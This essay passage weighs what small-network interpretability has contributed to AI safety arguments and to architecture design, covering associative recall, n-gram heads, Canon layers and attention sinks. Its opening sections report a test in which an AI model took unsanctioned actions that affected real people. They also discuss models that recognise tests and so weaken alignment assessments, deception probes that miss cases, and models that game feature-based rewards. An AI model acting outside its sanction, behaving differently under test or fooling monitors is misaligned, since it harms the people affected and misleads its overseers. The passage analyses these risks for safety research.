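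Anthropic's system card for Sonnet 4.5, which reports the model's safety tests, also describes sparse autoencoder features that became more active during training and responded to fake or suspicious content. But the steering required only contrasting prompts, and researchers could develop that method directly on large models. Small networks contributed at most a way to find candidate features here, and some support for the idea that a model represents a concept as a direction.

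Steering is less necessary when an investigator can change the situation instead. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers a test by the UK AI Security Institute in which Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. The model may have done this because it thought everything was simulated. In October the institute reported that the rate of attacks did not fall when it replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real, unrelated person.

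That is evidence against the explanation, but it isn't conclusive, because the model may not have believed what it was told. A validated internal signal that the model believes a situation is real could help distinguish a model that disbelieves the warning from one that believes it and attacks anyway. Investigators would need to test the signal on cases where they already know whether the model believes the warning, and such cases are hard to create.

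### Certifying that a danger is absent

Developers now publish arguments that their models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner et al., 2025) concluded that the risk from misaligned actions by Anthropic's models was very low but not fully negligible. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed that report and a later one on Claude Opus 4.6. Its main disagreement with the later report was about how sensitive Anthropic's alignment assessment was, since a model that recognises tests could weaken it (METR, 2026). In a March version of the review, METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible, but suspected that some undesirable behaviours had gone undetected.

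Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* makes a more elaborate argument. It claims, among other things, that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that severe and pervasive misalignment unknown to Anthropic is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from other kinds of misalignment. The claim about unknown misalignment is based on experience with earlier models and with deliberately adversarial training, on how Anthropic trained the current models, and on the alignment assessment. Anthropic says that each of these four kinds of evidence makes such misalignment unlikely or somewhat unlikely.

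The combined strength of the four kinds of evidence depends on whether they could all be wrong for the same reason. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the initial probability of hidden misalignment is 20% and each kind of evidence halves the odds. The probability falls to about 1.5% if the four are independent, but only to 11% if they are so closely related that they amount to one piece of evidence. One possible shared source of error is a model's ability to recognise tests, which could affect both the current assessment and the record of earlier models. Anthropic lists among the argument's limitations that this ability may be more common than the company believes.

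Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) give METR's verdict from October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, but mainly because of the models' limited capabilities rather than safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

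Jurkovic and colleagues describe the review as relatively lightweight and based only on Anthropic's internal report, so it was not an independent examination of the models. Anthropic could also have vetoed publication, although METR says that Anthropic redacted nothing and that the conclusions did not change during the company's review.

They agree because a model that lacks the ability to cause a catastrophe is safe in that respect whatever mechanisms it contains, so evidence about its capabilities can support that conclusion without any understanding of its internals. But this evidence becomes weaker as models become more capable. If developers then want to rely on a model's internals, they will need searches with a known and very high detection rate. Neither the audit of the planted objective nor the deception probes establish such a rate.

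Research on small networks has so far contributed nothing to this kind of certificate. The most direct attempt to change that is ARC's plan to calculate the probability of a rare failure from a model's weights, but ARC has no general method for doing this, even for small trained networks.

### How much the small networks mattered

Developers could probably have built today's misuse probes even if nobody had explained how a small transformer works. The probes learn from labelled examples, and their designers improved them by changing how they train the probes and combine scores across tokens. Kramár and colleagues also had an automated system generate and test about 2,500 probe designs, and it found several good ones without any theory of how Gemini represents cyberattacks.

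The argument that small networks mattered relies partly on influence that is hard to measure. The DeepMind team no longer aims to reverse engineer whole networks, but it argues that this work gave researchers skills and tools that are useful for practical safety problems. Practising on small networks they could follow completely may have made some researchers better at designing steering experiments. Nobody can test how the field would have developed without that practice, and researchers would have got some of it from large models anyway.

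Small networks can show concretely how a monitor fails. One example is the toy network that stores two features in one number, h = x₁ − x₂. Suppose x₁ is the dangerous feature and a probe raises an alarm when h is above 0.5. The probe always catches x₁ when it appears alone with a value above 0.5. When x₂ is also present, with a random value between 0 and 1, the probe catches only 25% of these cases because x₂ cancels part of the signal.

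If x₂ accompanies x₁ only 5% of the time in the test data, the measured detection rate is about 96%. In a new setting where the two always occur together, the rate drops to 25%, although neither the network nor the probe has changed. Superposition was worthwhile because x₁ and x₂ rarely occurred together, and the probe is weakest on inputs that contain both.

Nobody has shown that interference between features causes the failures of deception probes in large models. A large model also has thousands of dimensions, so any two features should usually interfere much less than in the toy network. But the toy network suggests testing a probe on inputs that combine the dangerous feature with things that rarely accompanied it in the training data.

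## Design and training decisions

Developers can also use a mechanism found in a small network to design new models. They can test the idea by building a model around it and seeing whether that model does better, even if they don't know whether existing large models contain the mechanism. Some of the clearest examples come from attempts to replace attention.

Attention is expensive on long texts because every token can attend to all earlier ones, so the work grows with the square of the length. Recurrent models avoid this by carrying forward a memory of fixed size, called the state. State-space models are recurrent models that update the state by a linear rule:

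state(t) = A·state(t−1) + B·x(t), output(t) = C·state(t) + D·x(t)

In 2022 they still predicted text worse than transformers did, and researchers used small tasks to find out why.

### Looking things up in the prompt

In the associative-recall task, a model sees a list of key-value pairs followed by one of the keys, and must produce the matching value. After "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1 a", the right continuation is 2. An induction head can solve this by finding the earlier "a" and copying what came next. *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (Fu, Dao and colleagues, 2022) used this task and a close relative, partly because Olsson and colleagues had argued that the same ability accounts for most in-context learning.

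The table compares two-layer networks on the recall task with 125-million-parameter language models of the same designs on web text. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss. A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

| Design | Associative recall (guessing: 25%) | Perplexity on web text |
|---|---|---|
| S4D (state-space) | 86.0% | 24.9 |
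| Gated State Spaces | 78.0% | 24.0 |
| H3 (new design) | 99.8% | 21.0 |
| Transformer | 100% | 20.6 |

Fu and colleagues concluded that the older state-space models were poor at remembering what followed a particular token and at comparing tokens in different places. They designed the H3 layer to do both:

output = Q · SSM_long(SSM_shift(K) · V)

Q, K and V are three versions of the input. SSM_shift stores the last few tokens, and SSM_long can store something for the rest of the text. When the model reads the 2 in "a 2", SSM_shift still holds "a", so the inner multiplication passes the 2 into SSM_long. When "a" appears again, multiplying by Q passes the 2 to the output.

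H3 closed most of the gap to the transformer, but even here recall scores did not perfectly predict performance on text. S4D did better than Gated State Spaces on the small task and worse on text. Adding two attention layers improved both H3 and the older Gated State Spaces, bringing their perplexities to 19.6 and 19.8 respectively. The attention layers therefore fixed most of the older design's weakness without the H3 layer.

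Later designs followed the same approach. Mamba (2023) lets the current token affect how it updates its state, and its designers tested it on copying some tokens while ignoring others. *Zoology* (2023), by Simran Arora and colleagues, introduced a harder recall task with many queries per sequence. Arora's group then designed Based, which combines a fixed-size state with ordinary attention over a short window.

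Researchers have had to keep making the task harder. *The Effect of Layer Ordering in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) reports that many similar designs now solve the original version almost perfectly. *Switching Linear Attention* (2026) uses a version in which the same key has different values in different contexts. In *Olmo Hybrid* (2026), a transformer was near-perfect at recall but poor at tracking a changing state, while the reverse was true of a recurrent model. A hybrid of the two did well on both, and on a task that required both at once.

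### Do small tasks predict performance at scale?

Poli, Thomas and colleagues ran the largest test of this approach in *Mechanistic Design and Scaling of Hybrid Architectures* (2024). They scored 21 designs on six tasks, using networks with only two blocks that took minutes to train. Three tasks tested kinds of recall, and the others tested selective copying, compressing a sequence into one token, and memorising fixed facts. They also trained more than 500 language models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters.

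Designs with higher average scores on the small tasks had lower perplexity for the same compute. The relationship was strong among variants of one architecture and noisier across different architectures. Designs that had scored well on the small tasks, mostly mixtures of layer types, had up to 20% lower perplexity than the best existing designs at equal compute.

However, the small networks were too shallow to test mixtures of more than two sequence-processing layers. The ranking of designs also changed when Poli and colleagues trained on raw bytes instead of tokens, and attention-based models then did worst. The small tasks were the same in both cases, so their scores cannot have predicted both rankings.

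Small tasks may also measure what a design can learn rather than what it will learn from text. *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention* (2026) reports that several recurrent designs learn recall well when trained on it directly, but do not reliably learn it from ordinary language training. The paper traces the weakness to prefix matching, the step in which an induction head finds an earlier copy of the current token. Interventions in the last 20% of training improved recall without changing the architecture, state size or number of training tokens. A mechanism first described in two-layer networks thus helped researchers diagnose a weakness in these models and change how they trained them.

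### Building in n-gram heads

Akyürek, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Language Learning*, based a design more directly on a circuit. They trained small transformers on strings from randomly generated artificial languages. Each prompt contained 10 to 20 strings from one language, and the model had to continue in the same language.

In an eight-layer network with one head per layer, Akyürek and colleagues found two successive heads that attend to the previous token and a later head that uses their output. Given "A B C … A B", the later head attends to C because C follows an earlier "A B". An ordinary induction head would match only the final B. They called heads that match several tokens "n-gram heads".

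They then built such heads into language models with 340 million parameters. They fixed the attention pattern so that each head attended equally to every token that followed a match, and trained only what the head did with the information. Heads that matched one, two and three tokens replaced two of the ordinary layers, so the models stayed the same size.

| Model | Perplexity without n-gram heads | With n-gram heads | Reduction |
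|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 16.96 | 15.82 | 6.7% |
| RetNet (recurrent) | 16.55 | 15.86 | 4.2% |
| Gated linear attention (recurrent) | 15.65 | 15.24 | 2.6% |

The transformer's loss fell from about 2.83 to 2.76. In gated linear attention, heads that matched only a single token reduced perplexity by 0.7%, so most of the gain came from the longer matches found in the small network.

The transformer gained most, which is odd because it can learn these heads by itself. Akyürek and colleagues suggest that models of this size are not good at learning them from text. They trained on only 7 billion tokens, and an ordinary transformer might catch up with much more training. The experiment shows that the mechanism is useful for real language, but it doesn't show that a model with billions of parameters would benefit from having it built in.

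### Canon layers

In Part 4.1 of *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2025) considers associative recall too shallow to distinguish good designs and uses five harder tasks instead. In one, the model gets a list of which item follows which and must name the item several steps ahead without writing out the intermediate steps. For example, if Bob follows Ann, Cy follows Bob and Dee follows Cy, the item three steps after Ann is Dee. The other four tasks test reasoning with many dependencies, storage of facts, calculation with memorised facts, and grammar-like structure.

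Allen-Zhu argues that transformers waste attention on moving information between neighbouring tokens, which is what a previous-token head does. A Canon layer moves it directly:

h′(t) = h(t) + w₀·h(t) + w₁·h(t−1) + w₂·h(t−2) + w₃·h(t−3)

Here h(t) is the list of activations at position t, and each weight list multiplies it entry by entry. In a similar experiment, Olsson and colleagues mixed each key with the previous one, but Canon layers reach further back and can sit at four points in every layer. They add less than 0.2% to a transformer's parameters. On the small tasks, they let transformers reason two to four times as many steps ahead. Even fixed random weights gave large gains, so the mixing seems to matter more than its exact form.

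The benefit almost disappeared in models with 1.3 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens, a common scale for academic research. Random variation between training runs could change accuracy by 2–4 percentage points, more than most differences between designs. In Part 4.2, Allen-Zhu (2025) therefore trained 64 models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters on 1 to 2 trillion tokens each.

| Finding in networks below 100 million parameters | 1.3 billion parameters, 100 billion tokens | 1.3–8 billion parameters, 1–2 trillion tokens |
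|---|---|---|
| Canon layers improve transformers | No clear gain | Confirmed in every matched comparison |
| With Canon layers, gated linear attention matches the more elaborate Gated DeltaNet | Matched, but within the noise | Confirmed |
| Recurrent models are poor at retrieval | Visible but less convincing | Confirmed |
| Recurrent models learn multi-step reasoning more slowly | All models failed | Still untestable, since no model reliably beat guessing |

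At 8 billion parameters, the transformer with Canon layers scored 62.4% on MMLU, compared with 60.6% for the ordinary transformer, and needed about 30% fewer tokens to reach the ordinary model's final score. The Canon models also used a different encoding of word order, so the comparison measures the combined effect of both changes. Because each large run cost about $100,000, Allen-Zhu varied the learning rate instead of repeating runs with new random seeds.

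This is unusually good evidence that small networks can predict which designs will work in models up to 80 times larger. But Allen-Zhu found Canon layers by measuring what small networks could do, with little analysis of their circuits, so the result supports testing designs on small networks more than it supports mechanistic interpretability. Two much larger open models, Inkling with 975 billion parameters and Marin with 535 billion, have since added similar layers. Their developers may have got the idea elsewhere, since Mamba and several other recurrent designs already mixed neighbouring tokens in a way that Allen-Zhu traces to H3.

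### Attention sinks

Attention sinks are a useful comparison because researchers discovered them in large models. A head's attention shares must add up to 1, so the head has to attend to something even when no token is relevant. In 2023, Guangxuan Xiao and colleagues described how many heads then direct their attention to the first token. For *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025), Qiu, Wang and colleagues trained an ordinary model as a comparison. In that model, the first token received 46.7% of all attention on average, and 83% in one layer.

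OpenAI's GPT-OSS models give each head an alternative, which *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) describes as a "skip" option. If s(i,j) is the score that position i gives to position j, the attention share becomes

A(i,j) = exp(s(i,j)) / (exp(b) + Σₖ exp(s(i,k)))

where training sets b for each head. Suppose four tokens all have a score of 0. Normally each would get 25% of the attention. With b = 4, the four together get only about 7%, and the head adds very little to the residual stream. The Chinese company MiniMax tried this too, but *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) reports that the first token remained a sink in several heads, and the company left the change out.

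Qiu and colleagues, most of them in Alibaba's Qwen team, instead multiplied each head's output by a gate:

gated output = output · σ(W·x)

The function σ gives values between 0 and 1, and x is the input at the current position, so the model can reduce a head's output to nearly zero when that output isn't useful. In a model with 15 billion parameters, the gate reduced the first token's share of attention from 46.7% to 4.8% and perplexity from 6.03 to 5.76. Adding heads or MLP parameters instead reduced perplexity only to about 5.95. The gate also made training more stable, and Alibaba used it in Qwen3-Next later that year.

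Interpretability mostly explained this improvement after the fact. Qiu and colleagues compared about 30 variants, found that gating the attention output worked best, and then investigated why. Yelysei Bondarenko and colleagues had already used a similar gate in 2023 to prevent extreme activations in smaller models.

*Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (2024) later reproduced sinks in small, simple transformers on a toy task. The model usually predicts a character from the current one, but after certain triggers it has to copy the preceding character. The researchers drew predictions from this work that they could check in large models. However, *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel, 2026) traced GPT-2's sink to three interacting components and found that models lacking any one of them still form sinks. A repair aimed at GPT-2's circuit might therefore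 fail in other models, whereas using the gate doesn't require knowing which circuit causes the sink.

### Why a rough guide can be enough

Developers can act on weak evidence from small networks because a test usually exposes a bad design before anyone builds the full model. Suppose a laboratory has 20 ideas, two of which would help at scale. A large test costs $100,000, as in Allen-Zhu's study, and a small one costs $1,000. The other numbers are made up, including the small test's pass rates of 80% for helpful ideas and 20% for useless ones.

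| | Large test of every idea | Small test first |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas that get a large test | 20 | 5.2 on average |
| Helpful ideas found | 2 | 1.6 on average |
| Total cost | $2,000,000 | $540,000 |
| Cost per helpful idea | $1,000,000 | about $340,000 |

The small test cuts the compute needed to find a helpful idea by about two thirds, even though more than two thirds of the ideas that pass it are useless. Each useless idea that passes wastes one large run. A safety certificate that was wrong as often would be worthless, because developers would rely on it with no better test afterward to catch the errors.

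However, the later test corrects only the mistake of accepting an unhelpful idea. If the small test rejects a helpful one, nobody builds it, so the mistake goes undiscovered. For example, a laboratory that had judged Canon layers by their results in models with 1.3 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens would probably have dropped them.

### The alternative of scaling laws

Developers can also predict a large model's performance without knowing anything about its mechanisms. They train a series of smaller models, fit a curve to the results and extend it. Poli and colleagues, for example, found that the best perplexity P for a given amount of computation depends on the total size M of a model's state roughly as

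P ∝ M^(−0.28)

Doubling the state goes with about 18% lower perplexity. The exponent was the same for all the architectures tested, but the height of the curve differed. Using this formula doesn't require knowing what the model stores in its state.

Scaling laws are more useful for choosing a model's size or amount of training data than any circuit found in a small network. However, they do not suggest new designs, and a model with a good average loss can still lack a particular skill. At 8 billion parameters, all of Allen-Zhu's recurrent models had lower perplexity on Wikipedia text than the ordinary transformer. Allen-Zhu also gave the models five people's birth years, mixed with 2,000 tokens of unrelated text, and asked for one of the years. The best recurrent model was right 68% of the time, while the transformers were right more than 97% of the time. *Retrievit* (2026) likewise warns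 that researchers who choose hybrid designs by their loss may overlook recall. Work on induction heads and associative recall gave researchers a reason to measure recall separately.

### Failures that cheap tests miss

MiniMax's comparison of attention designs depended heavily on the choice of test. *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?* reports that the company's small hybrid models matched full attention on standard benchmarks, but a larger one had clear deficits in multi-step reasoning. MiniMax developed a new test for this weakness and improved the hybrid until the deficit seemed to disappear. It still did not know whether the new test would predict performance at a larger scale, and it used full attention in its next model, M2. LMSYS (2025) calls benchmarks a "leaky abstraction" in a blog post about the episode.

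Other failures appear only when the conditions of use change. On texts of up to 32,000 tokens, Qiu and colleagues' gated model scored 79.8 and their ordinary model scored 79.5. When the researchers extended both models to 128,000 tokens without retraining them, the gated model scored 58.8 and the ordinary model scored 31.7. A developer who tested only the shorter texts would have seen little reason to prefer the gate. Rare failures are even harder to detect, because an ordinary benchmark has too few questions to reveal them.

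Training choices based on a model's own features carry a similar risk. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) uses interpretability to shape what a model learns, and *Features as Rewards* (2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, proposes using features as the reward in training on open-ended tasks. As with training against a probe, a model rewarded this way may learn to activate a feature that tracks factual accuracy without becoming more accurate. Developers would have to check the answers by other means to find out, which is hard on open-ended tasks.
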